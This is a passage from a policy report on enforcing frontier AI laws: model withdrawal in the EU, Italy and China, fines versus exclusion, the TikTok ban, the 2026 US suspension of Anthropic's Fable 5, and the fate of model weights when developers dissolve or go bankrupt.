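| If the company does not report | Fine, or an evaluation of the model | Fine; a poor answer can also help to justify a ban | The service cannot lawfully launch, and officials can suspend it if it does |
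| If officials find a fault | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines | Limit or ban on data processing; fines | Refusal of the filing, an order to correct the fault, or suspension |
| Way back | Binding commitments, but no set procedure after a withdrawal | Conditions set by the Garante | Correct the fault and complete the filing |

Of the three, the EU most clearly separates the penalty for failing to disclose from the removal of a model. A provider that does not answer a request for information faces a fine and an inspection, and the inspection may give regulators a reason to remove the model. This protects a company from losing its market over a late document, but a company with something to hide can delay removal for months by answering slowly or in part. China hardly separates the two, because one procedure decides both whether the provider has filed and whether officials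 accept the model.

Italy's practice lies between the two. The Garante had to show only that OpenAI appeared to be handling personal data unlawfully, not that ChatGPT had harmed anyone. The GDPR requires companies to tell people how they use their data, so a missing explanation is itself a breach, and OpenAI could fix part of the breach by publishing one. A law for frontier developers could work similarly if the missing document were one the public or the regulator needs to judge a risk, but it would work less well if the document were a list of owners.

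### Political use

Officials who can remove a model can also threaten to remove it to help domestic companies, punish a critic or gain an advantage in a trade dispute. President Trump already accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tension with the US. This accusation is easy to make against the Commission because politicians lead it, and it both investigates companies and decides their penalties.

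Little evidence so far supports the accusation. The two companies themselves disclosed that their models had broken into other organizations, so the Commission had a real reason to question them. It also sent requests to more than 30 other companies about missing training-data summaries. But it has not published the full list of recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether it treated European developers the same way.

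The Garante, which is independent of the Italian government, acted against an American company and then a Chinese one under the same law. Two cases cannot prove that it is impartial, but they are hard to explain as protection for an Italian rival, since Italy had no chatbot of comparable size. OpenAI also knew the conditions for its return, and the Garante let it return once it had met them.

China's system supports the objection much better. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars content that incites people to subvert state power, so officials who reject a chatbot for its political answers are applying the rules as written. They can do this because the filing procedure lets them judge the product's content, which New York's disclosure statement does not.

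The danger also exists without such a law, as Anthropic's nineteen-day suspension in the United States showed. The EU at least has published rules, but the phrase "necessary and appropriate" leaves the Commission a great deal of discretion over withdrawals. The Commission could reduce the suspicion by publishing, before it first uses the power, what evidence would justify removing a model and what the provider would have to do to bring it back.

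## Whether a regulator would shut out a large developer

The European Commission has had the power to remove an AI model from the market since August 2026 but has not used it, and a large developer might reasonably wonder whether it ever will. Losing a market usually costs such a company far more than a fine, but officials may not want to cut off a service that millions of people use. Supporters of fines say that a modest penalty a company expects to pay deters it more than a ruinous one it never expects to face. Supporters of exclusion answer that even a certain penalty deters nobody if it is too small to notice.

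### Fines and lost sales

Suppose two companies each make a tenth of their sales in the same market, which might exclude them. One has annual revenue of $500 million, roughly where New York's heavier duties begin, and the other has $65 billion.

| Sanction | Company with $500 million | Share of revenue | Company with $65 billion | Share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, $1,000 a day for a year | $365,000 | 0.07% | $365,000 | 0.0006% |
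| FRONTIER bill, $10,000 a day for a year | $3.65 million | 0.7% | $3.65 million | 0.006% |
| FRONTIER bill, $1 million a day for a year | $365 million | 73% | $365 million | 0.6% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | $15 million | 3% | $1.95 billion | 3% |
| One week of exclusion | $960,000 | 0.2% | $125 million | 0.2% |
| One year of exclusion | $50 million | 10% | $6.5 billion | 10% |

The table assumes that sales are spread evenly through the year, that every customer returns afterwards, and that each company pays the maximum fine. It also counts revenue instead of profit. A company that stops serving customers saves some computing costs, so its real loss would be smaller. Any customers who left for good would add to the loss.

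New York's daily fine is trivial for both companies. The FRONTIER bill's fine of a million dollars a day, which would apply to breaches such as failing to publish a safety framework, could ruin the smaller company but would matter little to the larger one. A day of exclusion costs the smaller company about $137,000 and the larger one about $17.8 million. On these assumptions, a million dollars a day is harsher than exclusion only for companies with less than $3.65 billion in revenue. The EU's fine, like the cost of exclusion, rises with revenue, and it equals about sixteen weeks of exclusion for either company.

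Exclusion can be a strong threat even if it is unlikely. A year of it would cost the larger company almost eighteen times as much as a year of million-dollar fines, so the company should fear a 6 percent chance of exclusion more than the certainty of those fines. Exclusion would cost the smaller company less than the fines. The sanction therefore adds the most deterrence against the biggest developers, which officials would also find hardest to shut out.

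The bill's penalty for defying an emergency order, up to $10 million a day, is weak against a company of that size. If the larger company made half its sales in the United States, it would lose about $89 million a day in revenue by obeying an order to stop everything. Paying the fine would be cheaper than obeying unless running costs consumed nearly nine tenths of that revenue. The bill would then have to rely on its injunctions and prison terms to make the company obey.

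### Severe penalties and believable ones

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that people decide whether to break a rule partly by the expected punishment, which is the probability of being punished multiplied by the severity. Raising a penalty costs a state little, but catching more offenders takes staff and money. This favours severe penalties that the state rarely imposes.

The calculation goes wrong if a regulator is less likely to impose the larger penalty. Suppose a regulator would certainly impose a $100 million fine, but there is only a 1% chance that it would order an exclusion costing $6.5 billion. The expected cost of exclusion is $65 million, so the fine is the stronger threat. A company may put the probability of exclusion even lower if it expects customers' anger to prevent it.

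Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite offered a way around this problem in their 1992 book on responsive regulation. They wanted a regulator to begin with persuasion and, if the company kept resisting, to move up through warnings and penalties to suspension and finally revocation. Most companies give way early because they can see what comes next. The regulator needs the milder sanctions as well as the drastic one, because it may find it politically impossible to use a drastic sanction over an ordinary breach.

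New York's RAISE Act imposes fines as its milder sanctions and a ban as its most severe, but nobody has an express power to enforce the ban. Past practice in other fields also suggests that officials hesitate to shut companies out. The securities regulator mostly removes dormant companies, and the pesticide regulator waited nine years before threatening an active one. A legislature can try to prevent this hesitation by making the ban automatic, as Congress did with TikTok.

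### The TikTok ban

In April 2024 President Biden signed a law that required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business or lose the American market. The law acted largely through other companies. It forbade app stores to distribute TikTok and web hosts to support it, according to Michigan Public's *TikTok is back online in the U.S* (2025). Mobile World Live put the possible fine at $5,000 per user. TikTok had over 170 million American users, according to Fortune (2025), so the theoretical maximum fine was about $850 billion.

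ByteDance did not sell in time. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. On the night of the 18th, the day before the law took effect, TikTok shut off its service in the United States, and Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores. Officials in the outgoing administration had said they would leave enforcement to Donald Trump. He promised to postpone the ban, and the service returned after about fourteen hours. On 20 January, his first day in office, he ordered a delay of 75 days, the first of several.

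An automatic ban that the Supreme Court had upheld did not keep TikTok off the market for even one full day. Nearly half of all Americans used the app, which gave any president a reason to avoid enforcing the law. Trump may also have wanted time for a deal, since he had suggested a joint venture with an American partner. Other companies with large audiences have probably noticed that ByteDance missed the deadline and kept its market.

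Apple and Google were much more cautious. Trump's order directed the attorney general to write to each company that did business with TikTok, confirming that the company had not broken the law and faced no liability. But legal experts warned that the app stores could still face heavy fines, and both kept TikTok out for nearly a month. KSL's *TikTok returns on Apple, Google app stores* reports that they restored it in mid-February, after the administration assured them that it would not fine them. One app was worth little to them compared with the possible fines, so the threat deterred them even while the president was disavowing it. TikTok's web hosts evidently accepted his assurance sooner, because the app could not have run without them.

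An AI law that fined cloud companies and app stores for carrying an unregistered model might therefore remain effective for a while even if officials became afraid to enforce it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The US government's suspension of Anthropic's newest models is a closer test of whether officials would shut out an AI developer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to stop customers from using that model's advanced hacking abilities. On 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those it employed, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

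*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. Its other models stayed available.

The order was a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that it required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. It was an "is informed" letter, a private notice that lets the Commerce Department impose an export licence requirement on a company immediately, without a public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control chip sales to China, but never this broadly.

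Lutnick cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to set interim controls on emerging technologies. An export control expert said the department had never used that power, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain. Users receive a model's answers but not its weights or code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Rozenshtein thought the authority at least plausible but doubted that remote use alone was an export.

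The two sides gave different accounts of why the government acted. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said the technique exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. A person close to the company said the government had tested Fable and approved its release.

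Lutnick let selected American organizations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Customers began to regain access to Fable the next day, though Anthropic was still arranging to bring it back to the large cloud platforms, according to International Business Times UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze*. In return, Anthropic had promised to address security risks and work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

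This is strong evidence that a large developer can't count on its size for protection. Investors had valued Anthropic at 965 billion dollars, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it still obeyed an order it considered mistaken. But the government claimed to be preventing a danger, which is easier to defend in public than shutting down a service over a late disclosure. The order also withdrew only two of the company's models, one of which had been on general sale for three days.

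The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on comparable models from other developers. A company on good terms with the White House might conclude it had little to fear. Just Security urged the department to publish the threat it saw and the steps that would remove it, which would also have shown other developers how to avoid the same treatment.

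Even so, the order may have influenced OpenAI. Two weeks later, the company agreed to a White House request to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small number of government-approved partners, though it said that such a process should not become the long-term default (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Under Ayres and Braithwaite's theory, companies are more likely to agree to a request when they have just seen the sanction that could follow a refusal. OpenAI may also have had its own reasons for caution with such a capable model.

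### Who loses the service

Excluding a developer can harm its customers, who have no say in whether it files its reports. Legion LegalTech, an American company with software developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June over the loss of the model Fable. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model was integral to building and running its platform. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Business Today (2026).

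This is hard to accept entirely. Fable had been publicly available for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026), and Legion could still use Anthropic's older models. A company that had spent a year building on one model, and then lost every model from that developer, would have a much stronger case. It would have to rewrite its instructions for another model, test the results again, and perhaps ask its customers to agree to the change.

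Hospitals may not know that they depend on a particular developer. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will build products on Claude for clients in healthcare and the public sector, and that DXC Technology will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on. A hospital that buys such a product has a contract with its supplier, not with Anthropic, so a regulator's warning to the developer might never reach it. Staff who use the model to draft letters can go back to writing them themselves, but suddenly losing access could delay treatment if the hospital has reorganized how it sorts urgent cases around the model.

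Government departments face the same problem, and some also need the models for security work. In June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in support of Anthropic, and leaders from companies including Nvidia and Adobe asked the administration to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A model that finds software flaws is useful both to hackers and to people who want to repair the flaws, so an exclusion takes the model away from defenders without stopping hackers who have another one.

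Some customers will move to a less accountable supplier. When TikTok went offline, thousands of its users joined RedNote, another Chinese app, so the move did not address the security concern behind the law. During the Fable suspension, investors warned that Chinese competitors with open-source models would gain ground. If New York shut out a developer for an overdue filing, some of its customers might download a foreign model whose developer had filed no disclosures.

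None of this would matter much for a stoppage of an hour or two, which customers already have to plan for. A regulator could make longer stoppages less damaging by requiring critical services to keep a second supplier. That would cost money, but it would also protect a hospital if its developer had a technical failure or went out of business. Congress has a reason to consider this requirement because the AI Kill Switch Act, which House members proposed in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model after a catastrophic incident. The bill raised concerns about business continuity, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

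### Narrower exclusions

Officials would find it easier to use a sanction that doesn't interrupt service to existing customers. The simplest is to bar the developer from releasing new models until it files the required disclosure. The developer would fall behind its competitors, which is a serious penalty in an industry where a leading model may stay ahead for only a few months. The ban suits a missing transparency report especially well, because that report is due when the model is released. It should exempt security fixes so that known weaknesses can be repaired.

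Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER bill, an emergency order against a model also covers any version the developer makes by further training, unless the order provides otherwise. This stops a developer from avoiding the order by slightly changing the model and renaming it, but it could also block a repaired version. An order should therefore list the changes that would allow the model to return.

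A ban on new customers costs a developer little at first and more every week. The company in the earlier example, with 65 billion dollars of revenue, sells 125 million a week in the market concerned. If new customers would have raised those sales steadily by half over a year, the ban would be costing the company about 16 million dollars a week in lost sales after thirteen weeks, and about 62 million a week after a year. The company would have a growing reason to file, and the regulator would not have to make a new and more controversial decision each month.

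TikTok was accidentally subject to something close to a ban on new customers. While Apple's and Google's American stores didn't carry the app, people who already had it could keep using it, but new users couldn't get it from those stores. This lasted nearly a month, whereas the complete blackout lasted about fourteen hours. One case can't establish that narrower bans survive longer, but existing users had much less to complain about. For an AI developer, the law would also have to define a new customer. Otherwise, a software company with an old account could add a million users of its own.

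Governments can also stop buying from a developer. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) notes that defence contractors were already unable to use Anthropic's products for Pentagon work when the Fable order arrived. The company did not give in to the Pentagon but sued it, and went on to prepare its share sale. The Fable order, which affected all its customers, led to almost daily meetings with officials and to new promises within three weeks. The comparison is imperfect because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to abandon limits the company considered important, while the Commerce Department wanted it to fix a security problem, which is easier to agree to. But a developer with plenty of private customers can probably do without government contracts, and the government loses a supplier.

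If a full exclusion is necessary, a wind-down gives customers time to move. An emergency order under the FRONTIER bill would have to include a timeline for compliance and could treat groups of users differently, so an official could stop public access first and give hospitals longer. Failing to file a list of owners poses no immediate danger, so a law requiring such filings could reasonably allow two or three months for the wind-down.

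A long wind-down also gives the developer time to lobby. ByteDance had about nine months between the signing of the TikTok law and the day it took effect, and a new president was about to take office when the deadline arrived. A regulator can reduce this risk by phasing in the restrictions. For example, it could bar the developer from taking new customers in the first week, from releasing new products in the first month and from serving ordinary business customers in the third, so that the developer loses revenue long before a hospital has to switch.

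## Firms that dissolve or go bankrupt

Revoking a developer's registration penalizes it only if it intends to keep trading. A developer that has run out of money, or whose owners have decided to close it, has already left the market. But its model weights still exist, somebody holds its records, its staff take what they know to new employers, and it may owe penalties that nobody will pay.

Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. It estimated its assets and its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*. That almost certainly makes it too small to be a large frontier developer,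 but a company that the frontier laws cover could fail in the same way.

Most of Character.AI's staff left first, when Disney hired 66 of its 86 employees, including the former chief executive. Disney is expected to pay them $180 million over three years, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*. That is nine times the $20 million it offered for a licence to the company's technology. Dick (2026) notes in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value* that an AI company's value can lie in unfinished technology and the people who know how to develop it.

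Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the auction for Character.AI's app and AI models, according to the Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part of its bid was $24.7 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The buyer had existed for less than three weeks. Its proposed contract covered the models' parameters, the training data and the records of users' consent, according to Exame's *Character.AI tem leilão marcado e oferta inclui chats* (2026).

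### Closing down without a bankruptcy

A company that can pay its debts may dissolve. Under the law of Delaware, where many American technology companies are incorporated, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years. During that time it can sue and be sued, sell its property and settle its debts, but it can't carry on its old business. A lawsuit that starts within the three years continues until it is resolved, even if that takes longer.

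If a developer dissolved in January 2028 and investigators discovered in March 2031 that it had hidden an incident, they would be two months too late for an ordinary suit. They could ask a court to appoint a receiver to act for the company, but this would be worthwhile only if the company still had property or insurance.

Before paying shareholders anything, the directors must provide for claims that, based on known facts, are likely to arise within ten years. Former shareholders may have to return money to meet a claim, but never more than they received. New York's list of a private developer's current and former owners would help investigators find these shareholders. Shareholders would have nothing to return if the developer had no assets left to distribute.

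None of this requires anyone to keep the company's safety tests. New York requires developers to keep the full text of redacted documents for five years, but a dissolved Delaware company normally lasts only three. The FRONTIER bill handles this better. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that redacted a public report would have to send the Under Secretary the complete version, so the government would still have a copy if the developer disappeared.

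If a buyer merges with the old company or buys its shares, the company's duties continue. If it buys only assets, such as the weights, it generally doesn't take on the company's liabilities, so a well-advised buyer will usually prefer to buy assets. The buyer does take on the liabilities if it agreed to, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is the old company under a new name, or if the parties meant to cheat creditors.

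### What regulators can do during a bankruptcy

A bankrupt American company usually enters one of two procedures. Under Chapter 11, its managers normally stay in charge while they reorganize or sell the business. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells everything and divides the money. In both, the filing triggers an automatic stay, which halts most lawsuits against the company and most attempts to collect what it owes.

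National Law Review's *From Chatbots to Chapter 11* explains that an exception for regulators lets a state keep enforcing its safety laws against a bankrupt company. The state can obtain an injunction or a ruling that the company is liable, but it can't collect a money judgment from the company's property. In *Penn Terra*, a 1984 case, a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an environmental order even though complying would use up the company's money. Filing an overdue disclosure statement would cost far less, so New York should be able to demand one from a bankrupt developer.

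A bankrupt developer that keeps serving customers must also keep obeying state law. According to Athrappully (2026), in *We Do Not Sell Your Personal Information*, federal law requires a company in bankruptcy to manage its property as state law demands, and the attorneys general who opposed Character.AI's sale relied on this rule. The 72-hour deadline for incident reports should therefore still apply, though the developer may have difficulty meeting it if all three contacts in its disclosure statement have left the company.

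Orders to fix a problem are less certain to survive bankruptcy. In *Torwico* (1993), an appeals court held that a company had to deal with a continuing environmental hazard because the state sought compliance rather than payment. In *Ohio v. Kovacs* (1985), the Supreme Court treated a debtor's duty to clean up a polluted site as a debt that bankruptcy could cancel, because he no longer controlled the site. By analogy, a court would be more likely to enforce an order to secure model weights while the developer still had them. Once someone else had the weights, an order for the developer to pay for guarding them would look like an ordinary debt.

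Fines work poorly against companies that go bankrupt. In a Chapter 7 liquidation, a fine that doesn't compensate anyone for a loss ranks behind secured lenders, the costs of the bankruptcy, wages, taxes and ordinary creditors. This ranking is justified because suppliers who did nothing wrong would otherwise lose money to pay for the company's offence. But it means managers who expect the company to fail have little reason to fear a fine.

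Character.AI's two sales total $44.7 million (Geoghegan, 2026, *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*), less than the lowest estimate of its liabilities. If a trustee liquidated the company and had little else to sell, nothing would be left to pay a fine with this low rank. In Chapter 11, the company can propose to divide the money differently, but a creditor can generally insist only on what it would have received in a liquidation.

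### An unpaid fee and a missing filing

New York's section 1428 bars a large developer from operating unless it has filed its disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. In bankruptcy, failing to file could have very different results from failing to pay.

Federal bankruptcy law forbids governments from revoking or refusing to renew a licence, permit "or other similar grant" solely because a bankrupt company has not paid a debt that bankruptcy can cancel. The leading case is *FCC v. NextWave* (2003). NextWave had bid about $4.7 billion for licences to use radio frequencies for mobile phones, agreed to pay in instalments, and filed for bankruptcy in 1998. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) declared the licences cancelled because NextWave had missed payments, and auctioned the frequencies again. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 against the FCC. The FCC said it had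 regulatory reasons for the cancellation, but the Court held that its motive did not matter because the missed payments had triggered the cancellation.

A disclosure statement is not a debt, so a developer cannot use *NextWave* to excuse a failure to file one. But the developer could rely on the case if DIGIT tried to shut it out only because it owed its share from before the bankruptcy. New York might answer that the federal rule does not apply because the state only receives developers' filings and grants them nothing. The developer would reply that a filing it needs to operate lawfully works like a permit. The developer's argument seems stronger, though no court has considered it.

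DIGIT can fine a company daily for a missing statement, but under the New York State Senate text it can demand only the amount owed for an unpaid share of the costs. In a bankruptcy, that amount would become another claim against the company. Any share for the period after the bankruptcy filing should be easier to collect, because courts generally give priority to the expenses of running a bankrupt business.

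DIGIT can avoid much of the problem by accepting a disclosure statement even when the developer has not paid. If it treated an unpaid statement as incomplete, the developer would have an argument under federal law against what should be a simple demand for names and addresses. The FRONTIER bill also combines a filing with a fee, so the Under Secretary should keep the two separate as well.

### A buyer that has never trained a model

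The frontier laws are aimed at companies that train models, which leaves a gap when someone else acquires one. Suppose Congress has passed the July text of the FRONTIER bill, and a developer with revenue of $50 million a month spends $60 million a month on AI development, on top of its other costs. At the end of March 2028 it goes bankrupt, stops work, and sells the weights of its only frontier model for $30 million to a new company that has never trained a model.

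| Question | Buyer | Seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it have the model? | Yes | No |
| Is it a frontier developer? | No, because it has trained nothing | Yes, because it once trained a frontier model |
| Is it "large" under California and New York law? | No | Until the end of 2028 |
| Is it "large" under the FRONTIER bill? | No | Until 1 December 2029 |

The seller earned $600 million in 2027, so under the states' previous-year test it stays large throughout 2028. It earned only $150 million from its business in 2028, so it drops out in January 2029. The FRONTIER bill's test covers spending over the previous 36 months and is repeated on the first day of each month. On 1 November 2029, that period would still include 17 months of the seller's spending, or $1.02 billion, which is just above the bill's $1 billion threshold. A month later the total would fall below the threshold, to $960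 million.

The seller has nothing to report for most of this time, because it neither uses nor sells a frontier model. The buyer has the model but does not have to publish a framework, file a transparency report or report an incident. The bill requires a frontier developer to report incidents that involve "a frontier model of such developer". If thieves stole the weights from the buyer in 2029, the seller could argue that the model was no longer its own, and the buyer could argue that it was not a frontier developer.

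The answer might change if the buyer modified the model. Even a lightly modified version is a frontier model, because the computing power used for original training and later fine-tuning counts together. But the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that trained such a model using enough computing power to cross the threshold, and the buyer would have used only a tiny part of that amount. California's definition also depends on how much computing power the person has used. A regulator could argue that a buyer who acquires the weights also takes on the computing power already used to train them, but the wording better supports counting only what the buyer used.

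Even if an investment fund with rich affiliates owned the buyer, that would not help either, because the size test applies only to companies that are already frontier developers. The FRONTIER bill also defines affiliates as companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns its subsidiary directly. A court would probably correct this drafting problem, but Congress could do so more easily.

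### Notice of the sale and emergency orders

Section 1428 requires a developer that sells its model to renew its disclosure statement, and the FRONTIER bill would require this by the date of the transfer. Neither text requires the statement to name the buyer, but DIGIT could and should ask for this. The duty is also hard to enforce when it matters most, because the daily fine applies to someone who develops, deploys or operates a model, and the seller no longer does any of these.

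If the Secretary of Commerce issued an emergency order restricting a model before the sale, the order would bind the developer, its successors and anyone to whom it transferred its rights. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover new models trained largely on the restricted model's outputs. After a sale, the Secretary might have nobody to restrict, because section 8 covers only development, deployment and internal use by a frontier developer. The government could still try other powers, such as the export controls it used against Anthropic.

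States might not be able to fill the gap, because the July text bans new state disclosure duties for anyone who "trains, or owns" a model. The buyer would escape the federal duties because it had not trained the model, and its ownership would exempt it from new state duties. This looks like a drafting mistake, and Trahan's rewrite could fix it by leaving stricter state laws in force.

### How states can influence a sale

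States have had some success in changing the terms on which bankrupt companies sell customer data. The DNA-testing company 23andMe filed for Chapter 11 in March 2025, when it held genetic information on about 15 million customers. The drug company Regeneron won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to stop 23andMe from selling the data without each customer's consent.

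TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then outbid Regeneron with $305 million. It promised in writing to follow the existing privacy policy, let customers delete their data, and set up a privacy advisory board. The court examined the buyer and approved the sale at the end of June, although some states still objected. It did not require each customer's consent, which the states had wanted.

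Under bankruptcy law, if a company has promised customers not to pass on their personal data, the court must have an independent ombudsman appointed to advise it on privacy before it can approve a sale that would break that promise. No similar official examines whether the buyer of an AI model can keep the weights safe.

Forty-two attorneys general oppose the sale of Character.AI's platform and the chats from more than 21 million American accounts, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Earlier in the case, states had set nine conditions for any buyer. Character.AI's standard contract for bidders contained none of them, so they would have to be imposed elsewhere, such as in the court's order approving the sale, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's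 user data conditions*.

The states also objected that the backers of Smirks and Pangs were unknown. Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale* reports that the proposed agreement allowed foreign investors whose identities only Character.AI would learn. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder only on condition that Character.AI reveal the bidder's backer, which was the investment firm Octave. A buyer of frontier weights could try to hide its owners in the same way, and New York's ownership list would reveal them only if the buyer was a large frontier developer.

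The announced Character.AI deal excludes the accounts of users under 18. The states say the contract still doesn't require the buyer to follow the old privacy policies or honour deletion requests after the sale, according to Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026). The company says the buyer is committed to its safety and privacy standards. A hearing was due on 7 and 8 December, but on 3 December the states and the privacy ombudsman asked to delay it by a week.

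For a frontier model, a state would want different conditions, such as proof that the buyer can protect the weights and a promise to report incidents. It would also need time to ask for them. The judge let Character.AI's lead bidder go forward eleven days after it was incorporated, and the auction followed a week later. A law could require the seller to notify the regulator at least 30 days before transferring a frontier model, and give the regulator a right to be heard.

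This would be especially useful when no bankruptcy judge is involved. Under state law, a failing company can hand its assets to someone who sells them to repay its creditors, and a lender that took the weights as security may be able to seize and sell them. Neither procedure guarantees a public hearing in federal court.

### Do companies take more risks when they cannot pay?

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) models companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on safety, and more spending makes an accident less likely. If the possible harm is greater than the company's total assets, the company acts as if the harm were only as large as those assets, because it can't lose more than that.

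Suppose an accident would cost the public $10 billion and has a 1 percent chance of happening. A $30 million safeguard that halved that chance would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the safeguard would reduce the expected loss of a developer with $2 billion in assets by only $10 million, because it can lose no more than it has. That developer would save money by not buying it. A developer that always has to pay for accidents will buy the safeguard only if it has more than $6 billion in assets.

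Shavell found that the problem can be smaller if a company is liable only when it has been careless. In the example, a developer that bought the safeguard would then owe nothing after an accident, so it would buy the safeguard if it had more than $3 billion. With $2 billion, it still would not. Shavell's paper is theoretical, so it explains why a poor company might take too much risk but does not measure how many do.

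In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), Judson Boomhower used Texas state records to measure the effect of making companies prove that they could pay. Texas began to require bonds from its oil and gas producers in the early 2000s. A bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay if the producer does not, for example by leaving a well unplugged. About 6 percent of producers left the market at once. They were mostly small firms and were more likely to have poor environmental records. Among the smallest 80 percent of firms, those that stayed cut oil production by about 4 percent on average. Environmental outcomes, including those related to groundwater, improved sharply.

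In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a parent company responsible for cleaning up its subsidiary's pollution. The ruling changed the law more in some parts of the country than in others, because some lower courts had been tougher on parents. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compares subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with subsidiaries whose parents did not. The first group's toxic emissions rose by 5 to 9 percent relative to the second. Production did not explain the increase, so these subsidiaries had apparently invested less in pollution control.

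These two studies are good evidence that companies respond to what they stand to lose, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be for AI developers. Factories release chemicals every year and report the amounts, whereas an AI catastrophe may never happen. Concern for its reputation may also give a developer more reason to be careful than a small oil producer has. The effect probably runs in the same direction for AI developers, especially those already close to failure.

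The study of parent companies points to a gap in the California and New York laws, which count a parent's revenue in the size test but do not expressly make the parent pay its subsidiary's fines. A conglomerate could limit its exposure to fines by keeping its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with few assets. Requiring the parent to guarantee the penalties would remove much of that advantage.

### Bonds and insurance

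A bond suits costs that a regulator can estimate in advance. If guarding a failed developer's weights and records would cost $2 million a year for five years, the law could require a bond of $10 million. At an assumed premium of 2 percent, the bond would cost the developer $200,000 a year, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue. It would pay for the work directly, so the state would not have to compete with other creditors for the money.

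The regulator should require the bond as soon as a developer becomes large, because a company close to bankruptcy may not find anyone willing to issue one, or may have to hand over cash as security when it has none to spare. Smaller frontier developers are more likely to fail, so they may need a bond more, but it could also drive out some careful ones. In Texas, the producers that left tended to have worse environmental records, but AI developers have no comparable history from which an insurer could judge them.

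Insurance is a better fit for harm to outsiders, which is much harder to predict, but it can't cover everything. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for American nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that this helps victims get money quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident could cause. Similarly, an AI developer with $1 billion of cover could have a model that caused $10 billion of harm, leaving $9 billion uninsured.

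Insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. Insurance works better if the insurer inspects the developer's safeguards and charges more when they are poor. Insurers have few past accidents on which to base prices so far, so if a legislature required a large amount of cover, they might not sell it. The legislature could start by requiring modest cover for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, because insurers can estimate what those cost.

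### Officers and wind-down plans

The people who ran a company can still be sued after it dissolves. The Kentucky Attorney General has sued both Character.AI and its two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. In bankruptcy, the automatic stay generally protects only the company, so a case against individuals can often continue, although a court can pause it if it would disrupt the bankruptcy.

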